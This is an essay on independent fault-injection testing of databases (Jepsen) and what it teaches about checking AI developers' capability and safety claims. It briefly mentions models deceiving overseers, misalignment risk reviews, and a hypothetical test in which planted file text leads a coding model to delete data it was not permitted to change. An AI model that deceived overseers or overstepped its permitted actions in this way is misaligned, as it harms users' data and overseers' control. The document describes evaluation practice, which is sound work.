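# Independent fault-injection testing of distributed databases and its lessons for AI evaluation

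## How independent testers check databases, and who checks AI developers

Independent fault-injection testing checks a database from outside the company that makes it (the vendor). A tester installs the software on several machines, deliberately causes failures while programs read and write data, and compares the results with the vendor's claims. Kyle Kingsbury, a software engineer, began publishing such tests in 2013 under the name Jepsen, which is now also the name of a consultancy and the software it uses. AI developers also make claims about their products, such as that a model can do a certain kind of work or is unlikely to cause a certain kind of harm. Several outside bodies now check those claims.

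### A bank transfer on three machines

A distributed database is software that copies or splits its data across several machines, called nodes, and coordinates them over a network. A bank, for example, might keep its customers' balances on three nodes, each with a full copy. If one node fails, the other two still have every balance, so customers can keep using their accounts while someone replaces it.

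Suppose Alice sends Bob 100 dollars. The bank's program, the client, sends the database a transaction, a group of changes that must happen together or not at all. This one subtracts 100 dollars from Alice's balance and adds 100 dollars to Bob's. In one common design, a single node, the primary, accepts all changes and forwards them to the other nodes, the secondaries. At some point the client receives a reply meaning that the database has safely stored the transfer. The transfer is now an acknowledged write, and the bank can print a receipt.

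The primary can reply as soon as it has changed its own copy, which shortens Alice's wait but briefly leaves the transfer on only one machine. It can instead wait for a secondary to confirm first, which makes every customer wait slightly longer but ensures that the transfer survives the loss of either machine.

Then a switch fails and cuts the primary off from the other two nodes. This is a network partition, in which all three machines are running but some cannot exchange messages with others. InfoQ's *Jepsen*, an article version of Kingsbury's first tests, lists misconfiguration, congestion, firmware bugs and backhoes among the causes of partitions. The other two nodes cannot detect whether the primary is dead, the link is dead or the link is slow, because in all three cases messages stop arriving.

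The database's designers had to decide in advance how it would handle a network partition. The software can refuse transfers on one side until the network recovers, which annoys customers, or keep both sides open and reconcile the copies later. The CAP theorem shows that during a partition no database can keep every node answering requests and also preserve linearizability, the rule that each operation appears to take effect at one instant between its call and its return. With both sides open, Alice can spend the same 100 dollars twice, once on each side. If the software later resolves the conflict by discarding one side's records, someone will have a receipt for a payment that is no longer in the database.

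Vendors state what their products guarantee by naming a consistency model. Jepsen defines a consistency model as the set of histories that a database is allowed to produce, where a history is the record of every operation in a test, including which operations overlapped in time. A pattern that the model forbids is called an anomaly.

"Serializable" means that transactions running at the same time have the same effect as if they had run one after another in some order. If Alice pays Bob while Bob pays Carol, the final balances must be the same as if one transfer had finished before the other began, and no report run in between may show money that has left Alice's account but reached nobody else's. Jepsen's *Serializability* explains that this order doesn't have to match the order in which the transactions actually happened. Bob can check his balance a minute after Alice gets her receipt and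 see the old figure without the database violating serializability. A database that answered every query as if no transfer had ever taken place would still technically be serializable, though most real products don't use this freedom.

"Snapshot isolation" is a weaker promise. Each transaction reads from one fixed snapshot of the data, and if two concurrent transactions try to change the same item, one must abort. Suppose a couple has two accounts with 60 dollars in each, at a bank that allows either account to go below zero as long as the total does not. Two withdrawals of 100 dollars begin at the same moment, one from each account. Each transaction reads a total of 120 dollars, calculates that 20 will remain, and updates the account it is withdrawing from. Because the transactions change different items, both go through, and the couple owes the bank 80 dollars. Jepsen's *Snapshot Isolation*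 calls this pattern write skew. Serializability forbids it, since whichever withdrawal came later in the order would have read a total of 20 dollars. A programmer who relies on serializability but gets snapshot isolation therefore has a bug that can occur even when every machine is healthy.

### The 2013 tests

In May 2013 Kingsbury published a series of blog posts on four well-known databases: PostgreSQL, Redis, MongoDB and Riak. Five virtual nodes ran on a single Linux computer, and a small program simulated five clients that added whole numbers to a set in the database. One client wrote 0, 5, 10 and so on, the next wrote 1, 6, 11, and each logged which of its writes had succeeded. During the run Kingsbury cut the network with firewall rules, restored it, waited for the nodes to settle, and then compared the logs with the numbers in the set. A write was lost if a client had logged it as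 acknowledged but its number was missing from the set at the end.

The result that people remember came from Redis. Its primary replied to clients before the secondaries had copied the data, and a companion program, Redis Sentinel, promoted a new primary when the old one seemed to have gone. Kingsbury separated the primary and one secondary from the other three nodes. The old primary kept accepting writes. After a few seconds Sentinel promoted a second primary on the larger side, and both took writes independently for the rest of the partition. When the network came back, Sentinel demoted the original primary, which destroyed any data stored only on that side. Redis had acknowledged 1,998 of 2,000 attempted writes, but only 872 remained, so 1,126 acknowledged writes, or 56%, were lost. *Knossos*, a later post about Redis on Kingsbury's site, repeats the figure.

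That percentage comes from one run, and a longer partition or a different split of clients between the two sides would have changed it. The InfoQ article warns that the probability of loss depends on the application, the network and the timing. The mechanism is the more robust finding. It would destroy acknowledged writes in any partition that led Sentinel to promote a new primary while clients were still writing to the old one.

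The same simple program produced quite different results elsewhere, and sometimes on the same product with other settings:

| Database and setting | Fault | Attempted | Acknowledged | Acknowledged, then lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PostgreSQL, single server | Partition between clients and server | 1,000 | 950 | 0 |
| Redis with Sentinel | Partition | 2,000 | 1,998 | 1,126 |
| MongoDB, no confirmation of writes (an earlier default) | Partition | 6,000 | 5,700 | 2,381 |
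| MongoDB, confirmation by a majority of nodes | Partition | 6,000 | 5,700 | 2 |
| Riak, latest timestamp wins | None | 2,000 | 2,000 | 1,434 |
| Riak, latest timestamp wins, clients take turns using a lock | Partition | 2,000 | 1,985 | 1,815 |
| Riak, conflicting copies of the set merged | Partition | 2,000 | 1,948 | 0 |

In the PostgreSQL test, no acknowledged write disappeared, but the final set held 952 numbers, two more than the server had acknowledged. The server had saved those two writes, but the connection broke before the confirmation arrived, so the clients received an error. A bank that treated such an error as a failure and sent the transfer again would pay twice. Riak's worst problem occurred even without a fault. When two clients wrote at about the same time, it kept the version with the later timestamp and dropped the other. With a data type that merged the conflicting copies,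 Riak kept all 2,000 numbers through a partition.

Redis's author, Salvatore Sanfilippo (antirez), replied that same year. He said Kingsbury had "attacked" the systems, and meant it as praise. He was comparing this to computer security, where outsiders routinely break products and vendors then fix them, and he thought it was a good idea for the database world "to show failure modes of systems against the claims of vendors".

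### Jepsen today

Jepsen began as a blog series. It now maintains an open-source library for writing tests, publishes free reports on particular systems, does paid analyses and teaches classes. It says it has analyzed over two dozen databases, queues and coordination services. That count is low, since its list of published analyses had 38 names by December 2025, with five separate reports on MongoDB.

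Jepsen is a small business. According to its *Analysis*, it works full time for one client at a time and charges a flat weekly rate, with a four-week minimum; most analyses take four to twelve weeks. Its clients are often the vendors of the systems it tests, and a published ethics policy covers every public report.

Jepsen tests databases by running real binaries, the same compiled programs that customers install, on real clusters. This is opaque-box testing, which requires only the system's ordinary inputs and outputs, not its source code. Customers could meet any bug found this way in production. Many test suites look only at healthy clusters, while Jepsen also tests systems when networks are faulty, clocks disagree, or some machines fail while others carry on. A component called the nemesis causes these failures. A generator produces random operations, which often expose combinations of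 inputs that a person writing test cases would miss. Another program, the checker, then reads the history of these operations and reports anomalies. Jepsen acknowledges that its tests vary from run to run and that "we cannot prove correctness, only find errors".

Jepsen still finds problems in databases. Jepsen (2026) reported that MariaDB Galera Cluster, under its recommended settings, acknowledges transactions before writing them to disk, so the cluster can lose them if several nodes crash in quick succession. Even without faults, it did not provide the isolation level its vendor claimed. Some systems do much better. A 2025 report on TigerBeetle, a database for financial transactions, listed seven crashes and only two safety issues. By contrast, in late 2026 Jepsen found 96 issues in ParticleDB, which Orkes built "for and with AI". Orkes had fixed most of them before the collaboration ended.

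### Who checks AI developers

No single organisation plays Jepsen's role in AI. Outside evaluators, who test models without belonging to the companies that built them, include nonprofits, a government institute, research groups and universities.

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that assesses the most advanced AI models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot exercise it ran early in 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The exercise examined the risk from AI agents (models that use software tools to carry out long tasks) working inside those companies. In October, Anthropic began giving a METR team access like that of its own employees, as it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Anthropic also named SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators.

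The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body set up in November 2023. The UK government says that it tests leading systems before and after release. By the time AISI published *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, it had evaluated more than 30 models and had shared the results mostly within government and with the companies concerned. Some of its work is now public, including a July 2026 joint assessment with its American counterpart, CAISI, which found that the Chinese model Kimi K3 trailed the leading closed American models in cyber capability.

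Apollo Research is known for testing whether models deceive the people who use and oversee them. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, also builds tests. With METR, it made MirrorCode, in which an agent must recreate a complex program in a different programming language without seeing the source code. METR (2026) reported that agents can complete tasks of this kind that would take a person weeks.

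The ARC Prize Foundation, another nonprofit, maintains a series of puzzle benchmarks called ARC-AGI. Through its verification programme, the foundation certifies scores on puzzles it keeps hidden, and a panel of academics audits the process. Five AI labs sponsored the third version of the benchmark. University researchers also test models independently, often through the same interface as paying customers.

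### Capability claims and safety claims

These evaluators deal with two kinds of claim. The first is a capability claim, which is a statement that a model can or cannot do some task. OpenAI made a prominent one in September 2026, when it launched GPT-6 Astra with a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games without instructions in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reported that the company declared the era of artificial general intelligence based on that score.

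The same day, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* also gave a score of 62.7% for the same model with the standard harness, the software around a model in a test. This harness is the same for every developer's model and carries forward only the notes that the model saves. The harness used for the 99.9% score relies on features that OpenAI built for its own models, which preserve hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations. Both scores are Astra's best across several levels of reasoning effort. At the level that produced the 99.9%, Astra scored 54.8% with the standard harness. ARC Prize says that testing with either harness answers a legitimate question, and it does not claim that Astra is a general intelligence. By 17 November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed a later OpenAI model, GPT-6.2, at 100%.

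A safety claim says that a model will not behave in some harmful way, or that the risk of harm is below some level. In its Risk Report of August 2026, for example, Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings as low, having called it very low in February, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its makers did not intend. The rating is a judgement about events that have not happened, and an outsider cannot rerun it like a set of games. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed it for METR by reading the company's internal version of the report.

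METR had much more evidence, including extensive unpublished data, when it reviewed another section of the same document, on the risks of letting AI do AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. The companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Readers therefore cannot follow the whole argument.

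Which parts of the practice that Kingsbury and others worked out on databases still work when the system under test is an AI model?

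## Turning a company's promise into a statement a test can refute

A Jepsen tester begins by searching the vendor's documentation and marketing for the sentence that states what the database guarantees, then quotes it and matches it to a consistency model. Every consistency model forbids particular anomalies, so the tester knows before running any transactions which anomalies in a history would show that the guarantee was broken. But the sentence may use a term with two definitions or contradict another page of the same website, and sometimes the vendor hasn't written one at all.

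### MySQL: a term with two definitions

MySQL, one of the world's most widely used databases, has a default isolation level called "Repeatable Read". An isolation level governs how far concurrent transactions can affect one another. Jepsen's *Repeatable Read* describes this one as similar to serializability, except for searches. If a transaction looks up everyone named Dikembe, another transaction may add or change a Dikembe before the first one commits, but individual rows that the first transaction has already read must stay as they were.

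The formal definition of Repeatable Read comes from the computer scientist Atul Adya. The SQL standard has its own definition, which Jepsen considers ambiguous. If a tester used only one of them, the vendor could easily reply that its database follows the other. In December 2023, Jepsen reported that Repeatable Read in MySQL 8.0.34 satisfied neither.

Suppose Alice has 100 dollars. One transaction reads her balance, then a second withdraws 30 dollars and commits. The first transaction then adds 10 dollars and reads the balance again. It sees 80 dollars instead of 110, because MySQL answers ordinary reads from a snapshot but applies updates to the newest committed version of the row. Jepsen calls this a violation of internal consistency, the rule that a transaction's reads must agree with what it has already read and written. Jepsen also found lost updates, in which two transactions read the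 same value and one overwrites the other's change.

The formal definition was useful when people disputed the result. On the mailing list of MariaDB, a database that began as a copy of MySQL's code, a correspondent offered an example that seemed to explain the discrepancies. Kyle Kingsbury replied that the example used a search, which Repeatable Read (RR) does not constrain. The report's tests had only looked up rows by primary key, he wrote, "and there RR is quite clear: MySQL's behavior is illegal". MariaDB's developers later added a setting to prevent several of the anomalies, though Jepsen's *MariaDB Snapshot Isolation* (2024) notes that Jepsen had not yet tested it.

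### RavenDB: what counts as a transaction

RavenDB's vendor advertised "ACID" transactions (atomicity, consistency, isolation and durability), and the formal version of isolation is serializability. But the vendor's FAQ mentioned snapshot isolation, and another page described nodes that keep accepting writes when the network cuts them off, which is incompatible with both serializability and snapshot isolation. In *RavenDB 6.0.2* (January 2024), Kingsbury had to work out which promise to test. The chief executive, Oren Eini, had said in a webinar that RavenDB used snapshot isolation by default, and Kingsbury treated that as authoritative. The documentation explicitly described "cluster-wide" transactions, the strongest setting, as serializable.

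The test ran on one machine with no injected faults. Its transactions read lists and appended unique numbers to them. In a five-second run with the default settings, 12,886 transactions used 975 lists, and 81 of those lists had a provable lost update. In one case, two transactions both read a list as 1, 2. One appended 3, the other appended 4, and both committed, although snapshot isolation requires one of them to abort. Many other lists had versions that could not belong to a single growing list, such as 1, 2, 3 followed by 1, 2, 4. Of the 975 lists, 481 showed one problem or the other. Cluster-wide transactions had a different problem, fractured reads, in which a transaction reads some but not all of another transaction's changes.

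Eini replied that in RavenDB a transaction is a single HTTP request, one message from the client to the server. By that definition, Kingsbury had counted several transactions as one, and the anomalies were not violations because nobody had promised isolation across those transactions. According to the documentation, however, a session, the object through which a program reads, changes and saves documents, "represents a single business transaction". Kingsbury asked several software engineers how they understood the vendor's claims and concluded that typical users would take a session to be a transaction. He kept that interpretation but also published Eini's.

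This seems the right way to handle a disputed promise. A customer building a payment system can rely only on the published words, and a vendor that could redefine them after a test would never fail. RavenDB now states in its *FAQ* that a transaction is limited to a single HTTP request, a clearer but much weaker promise for the next tester to check.

### etcd: a promise that fails on paper

etcd is a small database that other systems, such as Kubernetes, use to store settings and coordinate their work. Among its features are locks. A program acquires a lock, changes some shared resource, and releases the lock so that another program can take its turn. Users of a lock expect mutual exclusion, meaning that two programs never hold it at once.

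When Jepsen tested etcd 3.4.3 for a January 2020 report, the documentation gave no guarantee for locks, so Jepsen inferred one from how the maintainers told people to use them. A release announcement had shown a lock protecting a file on disk, and a maintainer had explained on GitHub that users could protect any resource they liked with a lock.

No lock service can keep that promise in an asynchronous network, where messages can take any length of time to arrive. A program may crash while it holds a lock, and other programs would wait forever unless the service could take the lock back. etcd therefore attaches each lock to a lease, which expires if the holder stops renewing it. But a holder that is only slow can also let its lease expire, and if another program then gets the lock, both will act as if they hold it. Even a service that could always tell crashed programs from slow ones would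 not solve the problem. Program A could send a change to a file server and crash, program B could acquire the lock and send its own change, and A's message could then arrive after B's.

Jepsen ran the test anyway and learned things it could not have learned from the argument. Locks with leases of one to three seconds generally failed within minutes, even on healthy clusters. With two-second leases, five competing processes and a pause every five seconds, about 18% of acknowledged updates disappeared. The test also exposed a bug in etcd, which did not check that a client's lease was still valid after the client had waited in the queue for a lock. The team could fix this bug, but the lock still could not guarantee that only one process at a time would act as its holder. Users can attach a rising number, called a fencing token, to every request so that the shared resource rejects requests from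 an earlier holder.

In the rest of etcd, reads, writes and transactions were strictly serializable (serializable in an order that also respects real time), although parts of the documentation had claimed less. The etcd team accepted that its lock example was misleading and adopted Jepsen's terminology. A page in etcd's code repository now explains that a lease-based lock service generally cannot provide mutual exclusion.

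### When nobody has promised anything

Package managers, such as npm, download the libraries a program needs. They depend on registries with copies and caches around the world, so they face many of the same failures as a distributed database. Developers assume that the same list of requirements will produce the same libraries on every machine, and that a new release will appear completely or not at all, but most package managers don't explicitly promise either.

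A tester could delay updates to half the copies of a package registry and show that two machines then install different libraries. The result would be useful, but it wouldn't refute anything, because the maintainers could say that the tool works as designed. The tester would first have to write down the missing promise, for example "the same requirements and the same registry contents always give the same versions", and ask the maintainers whether they accept it. Even without a test, their answer would tell users whether the tool is meant to guarantee this.

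### Three forms of AI claim

Few of the claims AI developers make come with a list of forbidden patterns. Most of the testable ones take one of three forms, and each form needs different evidence to refute it.

*The model can do X.* The evidence against this claim is a failure to reproduce the result under the conditions the developer described. ARC Prize's much lower score for GPT-6 Astra did not refute OpenAI's, because the harness was different. A failed reproduction is also weaker evidence than a lost update in a database, because the evaluator may have used the model badly. The claim therefore has to specify the harness, the number of attempts and the success rate, since a model that solves a problem once in 200 attempts can solve it but is unlikely to do so for a customer who asks once.

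One success refutes the claim that a model cannot do X, just as one fractured read refutes a claim of serializability. Any dispute afterwards tends to be about whether the model succeeded on its own. If a developer says that a model cannot break into a well-defended network unaided, and an evaluator's prompt supplies the crucial step, the developer can fairly object, so "unaided" needs a definition before the test.

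A single failure cannot refute the claim that *the model does X in at most a share p of cases*, because the claim allows for some. The evaluator has to measure a rate that exceeds p by more than chance would explain. Suppose p is 1% and the evaluator runs 1,000 independent cases. A model that fails exactly 1% of the time will fail 10 of them on average, but it will fail 12 or more about 30% of the time. It will fail 16 or more less than 5% of the time, so an evaluator willing to accept a 5% risk of wrongly rejecting the claim should require at least 16 failures. The evaluator also needs to define the population of cases to sample from, because a model that fails in 1% of ordinary conversations could fail in 60% of those where someone is trying to cause failures.

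"The model will never do X" can be tested like a "cannot" claim, because one case refutes either. Terms such as "robust" and "low risk" don't fit any of the forms until someone adds the missing details.

### Rewriting a safety sentence

Alan Chan notes in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, a post for the research organisation GovAI, that OpenAI's 2026 system card for its coding model GPT-5.3 Codex discusses avoiding "data-destructive actions". A system card is the safety document that accompanies a model's release. Stated as a claim, this would be something like "the model avoids data-destructive actions". Almost no test result could contradict that claim, because a model that wiped one disk in a thousand would still avoid such actions most of the time.

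A testable version might be:

> In at most 1% of 1,000 coding tasks drawn at random from a published collection, the model deletes or overwrites data that its instructions did not permit it to change. The model runs with default settings and no sandbox. For each task, an attacker may plant up to 500 words in a file that the model will read, and may try 20 versions after seeing the results. A task counts as a failure if any version causes such a loss. A program compares all files before and after each run, and two engineers from outside the company decide whether the instructions permitted each loss. If they disagree, a third decides.

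OpenAI has not made this claim, and the numbers are only examples. But each detail settles something that people could otherwise dispute after the test. The collection of tasks fixes the inputs. The limit on the attacker matters because someone with 20,000 tries will usually do better than someone with 20. The claim is about the model itself because it leaves out the sandbox, a barrier that restricts what the model's commands can reach. With the sandbox on, the same test would measure the whole product, which may be what a customer cares about. The 1% threshold lets the evaluator use the calculation above, and 16 failed tasks would refute the claim.

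The new sentence is also narrower than the old one. Chan points out that the card does not clearly evaluate whether the model stays within an agreed scope of autonomy, such as by pausing for approval when it should. Testing that would require a separate sentence and a different set of tasks. A vague safety claim often becomes several precise ones, and the developer may be willing to defend only some of them.

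### Behaviour specifications as documentation

AI developers' closest equivalent to database documentation is the behaviour specification, a public document that describes how a model should act. OpenAI has published its *Model Spec* since 2024. The 2025 version consists mostly of direct instructions to the model, including rules for deciding whose instructions take priority. Some instructions are hard rules that neither users nor the businesses building on the model can override, and others are defaults that they can change. Anthropic's specification for its Claude models, *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026 version), contains some things that Claude should never do but concentrates on factors for it to weigh in reaching "more holistic judgments".

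Unlike a database manual, OpenAI's Model Spec is partly a target, usually set for somewhere between the present and three months ahead. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) states that the Spec is "not a claim that our models already behave this way perfectly today". A violation therefore shows a gap between the model and OpenAI's intentions, and OpenAI can answer that training has not caught up. An evaluator could weaken that answer by testing only clauses that have been in the Spec for more than three months. The evaluator would need to track versions because the text changes. For example, OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record an update on August 18, 2026 that clarified how models should handle false premises and removed outdated guidance.

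Researchers have tested models against these texts in several ways. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model satisfies its developer's specification when the developer's own model is the judge, which is a deliberately low bar. It uses 46 statements from OpenAI's Spec, 49 from an earlier Anthropic constitution and 23 from the rules for Sparrow, a 2022 Google chatbot. GPT-4.1 generated test prompts, and the researchers kept 20 for each statement, or 2,360 in all. When the same model answered the prompts and judged the answers, 82% of answers met the developer's specification for Anthropic, 76% for OpenAI and 64% for Google. Averaging three judges from different companies instead gave similar results.

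The researchers chose prompts that would draw out both good and bad answers, so these figures don't show how often the models fail in everyday use. Google's figure is the hardest to interpret. Chan says it is unclear whether Sparrow's rules still apply to Google's models, so the test may have measured them against a promise Google no longer makes.

OpenAI has since published its own test, described in *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026). It has 596 prompts covering 225 clauses, and each prompt comes with a short note on what compliance means in that situation. GPT-5 Thinking grades every answer five times on a scale from 1 to 7, and the answer complies if the median is 6 or 7. Compliance rose from 72% for GPT-4o to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking, and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 87%. The model that did the grading scored highest, which is at least a reason to repeat the test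 with another grader. Guo and Wolfe caution that the prompts are simple and not adversarial, and that the totals do not reflect how important or common each situation is. They also set no compliance rate p that a model has to reach, so no score, however low, would refute anything.

### Can a text that calls for judgement be tested?

The obvious objection is that a behaviour specification has no formal model. A checker can decide whether a history is serializable without human judgement, but an instruction such as "weigh these considerations" rules out very little. The Future of Life Institute made this criticism of Anthropic's earlier constitution in *Indicator Behavior Specification Transparency* (2025). It argued that because the AI itself decides how to balance competing principles, the document does not explicitly specify the intended behaviour, especially when values conflict.

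There is good evidence that the problem is real and also affects OpenAI's more rule-like document. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated more than 300,000 requests that force a model to choose between two reasonable values, and gave them to 12 models. They scored how strongly each answer favoured each value, and found that the models disagreed substantially on more than 70,000 requests. Three models from different companies then judged whether answers from five OpenAI models complied with the Model Spec. Where the five OpenAI models disagreed most, all five broke the Spec on 9.7% of requests, compared with 0.7% where they disagreed least.

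Zhang and colleagues take such cases as a sign of faults in the Spec itself, because when five quite different answers all fail, perhaps no answer could have passed. In one of their examples, a user requests information that could be dangerous but has legitimate research uses. Providing it conflicts with the safety rules, and refusing conflicts with the instruction to assume good intentions. The inference is less convincing when all five models fail in the same way, since they may just share a flaw from training.

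The judges also had trouble, with pairs of them agreeing on only 68% to 77% of answers. Their overall agreement was 0.42 on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. One parent asked for a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change. One judge passed the answer because it contained nothing false, while another failed it for leaving out established science. Both readings of "factual" are defensible, much as "transaction" could be read two ways in RavenDB's documentation.

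Precise wording can also cause problems. OpenAI's clause on preventing imminent harm also limited the model to generic advice with a disclaimer. Ahmed and colleagues found that judges marked models down for explaining how to perform CPR, even though this would have helped save someone's life. They blame the clause's wording and the judges' narrow reading of it. A database tester might well report the violation and recommend changing the documentation, as Jepsen did with etcd's locks.

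Still, the objection applies to some sentences more than others. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* defends judgement over rules, but grants that rules can make a model's actions "more predictable, transparent, and testable", and keeps what it calls hard constraints for some high-stakes behaviour. Like a database guarantee, a hard constraint can be refuted by a single violation. In one case from OpenAI's test, an assistant must answer only with a single haiku and a user asks for three, so anyone can check the result. The legal scholar Yuval Shany, in a comment on the University of Oxford's website, observes that Anthropic's constitution ranks priorities and defines terms, even though much of it consists of broad principles. Rankings are also testable, because an evaluator can construct a situation in which two ranked priorities conflict and see which one the model follows.

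For the remaining clauses, a sensible precaution is to have several judges mark the same sample of answers before the main test. If they can't agree, the clause is not ready to be a pass-or-fail test, and the disagreement is worth reporting to the developer. This will leave gaps in what can be tested, some of them large. OpenAI expects trust in more autonomous systems to depend increasingly on skills that explicit rules do not capture, such as reasoning well about human values in context.

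Testing may also weaken specifications. Chan warns that pressure to demonstrate compliance could lead developers to make them vaguer or to leave out behaviour that is hard to achieve. AI would then be closer to package managers, whose users have expectations that nobody has promised to meet. Many AI developers are already in that position, since Chan counted only two, OpenAI and Anthropic, that had published a specification for their models.

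## Getting access to the system and fixing its configuration

Once the claim is precise, the tester needs a copy of the system to check it on. This is easy for most databases, because the tester can download the program from the vendor and install it on owned or rented machines. The tester doesn't need anyone's permission, and the vendor can't watch the test, stop it or replace the software halfway through.

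The tester also pins the version, installing one exact release and keeping it for the whole test. Jepsen's public list of analyses gives the version tested in every report, such as etcd 0.4.1 in 2014 and 3.4.3 in 2020. For the database Capela, it gives "dda5892", which identifies an exact state of the code. Anyone who doubts a result can install the same version and repeat the test, even years later.

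### NATS and the two-minute flush

Choosing the settings takes more judgement. NATS is software that passes messages between programs, and its JetStream component stores those messages on several nodes so that they survive a crash. When a program writes to a file, the operating system usually keeps the new data in memory and copies it to disk a little later. If the machine loses power in between, the data is lost. A program can request a flush, which forces the data onto the disk, but flushing takes time.

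Jepsen reported in December 2025 that NATS 2.12.1 by default acknowledged messages immediately but flushed data to disk once every two minutes. If one node loses power, the others still have the messages. If several lose power together or in quick succession, the cluster can lose messages it has already acknowledged. A cluster that receives 1,000 messages a second could have up to 120,000 of them waiting for the next flush.

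Synadia, the company behind NATS, answered that no single setting suits everyone, so operators can choose the flush interval and trade speed against durability. That describes the trade-off fairly, but it also means a tester who had set NATS to flush after every message would have published a much more favorable report on the same program.

The default settings are the natural place to start testing, because the vendor chose them and a customer who changes nothing will run them. Testing the strictest settings shows whether the software can provide the guarantees the vendor claims at all. A good report gives both results and includes the configuration files.

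Settings also determined how much data MongoDB lost in the 2013 tests. *Losing Data is Harder Than I Expected* (2025) describes a more recent experiment that ran a Jepsen workload on PostgreSQL while repeatedly crashing the primary. With synchronous replication, in which the primary waits for another node before it acknowledges a write, thousands of minutes of testing produced no data loss. Without it, the frequency of losses depended on the number of nodes, the write rate and the hardware, so a short test on the wrong machine could easily have made the weaker setting look safe. Jepsen's *MariaDB Galera Cluster 12.1.2* (2026) showed that testers can't assume a vendor's recommended settings are safe either.

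### Amazon RDS: a database on someone else's machines

Some databases are available only as a service, and others have a managed version that many customers prefer. With Amazon RDS for PostgreSQL, for example, Amazon Web Services (AWS) installs and runs PostgreSQL on its own machines. The customer gets two network addresses, one for transactions that write and one for transactions that only read. Testing a database through such a service is the closest that database testing comes to testing an AI model over the internet.

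Kingsbury (2025), in *Amazon RDS for PostgreSQL 17.4*, tested the version of this service that spreads its nodes across several data centres. He created clusters through the same interface as any other customer and rented one more machine to run the clients. The strongest isolation level available at both addresses was snapshot isolation, so that was the promise to check. Transactions read lists of numbers or appended to them, at about 150 writing and 1,600 read-only transactions a second in one two-minute run. That run contained this sequence, with two lists called A and B:

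1. The first transaction appended 9 to list A.
2. The second saw the 9 in A but found B empty.
3. The third appended 11 to list B.
4. The fourth saw the 11 in B but read A without the 9.

Transaction *i* takes its snapshot at time *s*ᵢ and commits at time *c*ᵢ. The second transaction saw the first one's change but not the third's, so *c*₁ < *s*₂ < *c*₃. The fourth saw the third's change but not the first's, so *c*₃ < *s*₄ < *c*₁. Together these inequalities put *c*₁ before itself, which is impossible. This anomaly is called a long fork, and similar ones appeared every few minutes on healthy clusters. Kingsbury found them in every version he tested, from the oldest AWS supported to the newest.

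Kingsbury injected no faults and triggered no failovers, so the report gives no evidence about how RDS behaves during a partition. He calls it "a cursory exploration". A customer can ask AWS to make another node the primary, but cannot cut the link between two nodes, set one node's clock wrong or discard data not yet written to disk. Nobody outside AWS could therefore repeat the NATS power failure on RDS.

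Kingsbury also could not learn the cause from the two addresses. He wrote that the anomaly should not occur in standard PostgreSQL, and that he had not observed it there. AWS confirmed the finding but disagreed about its scope. According to AWS's *Understanding transaction visibility in PostgreSQL clusters with read replicas*, ordinary PostgreSQL clusters with replicas have the same problem, and PostgreSQL's developers have discussed it since at least 2013. When a transaction commits, the primary first records it in a log and then removes it from a list of transactions in progress. New snapshots include the transaction only after it has left the list. Two transactions that commit at nearly the same moment can enter the log in one order and leave the list in the other. Replicas follow the log, so a reader on a replica may see the two changes in a different order from a reader on the primary.

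Opaque-box access was enough to show that the promise was false, but someone who knew the code was needed to explain why and to point out that customers who ran their own replicas were also affected.

### Licences that forbid publishing

People who can test a database may not be allowed to publish the results. In the early 1980s David DeWitt, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, and two colleagues timed several databases on the same queries and published the results with the products' names. Oracle's database was very slow. DeWitt recalled in an interview for *DB Test Pioneer Makes History* (Dyck, 2002) that Oracle's chief executive, Larry Ellison, telephoned the head of the department and said, "You have to fire this guy". The university refused. Oracle and other vendors then added a term to their licences, now known as a DeWitt clause, that forbids customers to publish benchmark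 results.

Such clauses still exist. A developer licence on Oracle's website forbids users to disclose benchmark results without the company's consent, and a licence for US federal buyers has a similar ban (Oracle, 2025). Brent Ozar's *The DeWitt Clause* notes that Microsoft's SQL Server licence also requires written approval. It isn't clear whether "benchmark" covers tests for lost writes as well as tests of speed, but a small consultancy may not want to settle the question in court. Oracle also owns MySQL, but the community edition has an open-source licence, so Jepsen didn't need consent to publish its findings about that database.

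DeWitt, in *The Wisconsin Benchmark*, argues that the benchmark had its effect because it named the products. Vendors had to fix the slow parts of their databases to stay competitive, and the large differences between products in 1983 gradually disappeared. Two later benchmarks by Wisconsin researchers each tested only one system, and vendors ignored them.

Some vendors have since dropped the ban. Databricks' *Eliminating the DeWitt Clause for Database Benchmarking* (2021) announced one such change, and Dicken's *Transparency in benchmarking* announced another for the database company PlanetScale. AWS's current terms allow customers to test its services and publish the results if they disclose everything needed to repeat the test and let AWS test their own products in return. A careful tester would meet the first condition anyway, and the second matters mainly to competitors. Services still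 in beta are an exception, because AWS treats observations about them as confidential.

### What AI developers' terms forbid

AI developers' terms mainly restrict how people may use a model, rather than whether they may publish what they find. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* forbid customers to use its models to build competing products, or to reverse-engineer or duplicate the service. Their list of use restrictions does not mention publishing test results. OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* prohibit automatically extracting data or output and bypassing "any protective measures or safety mitigations".

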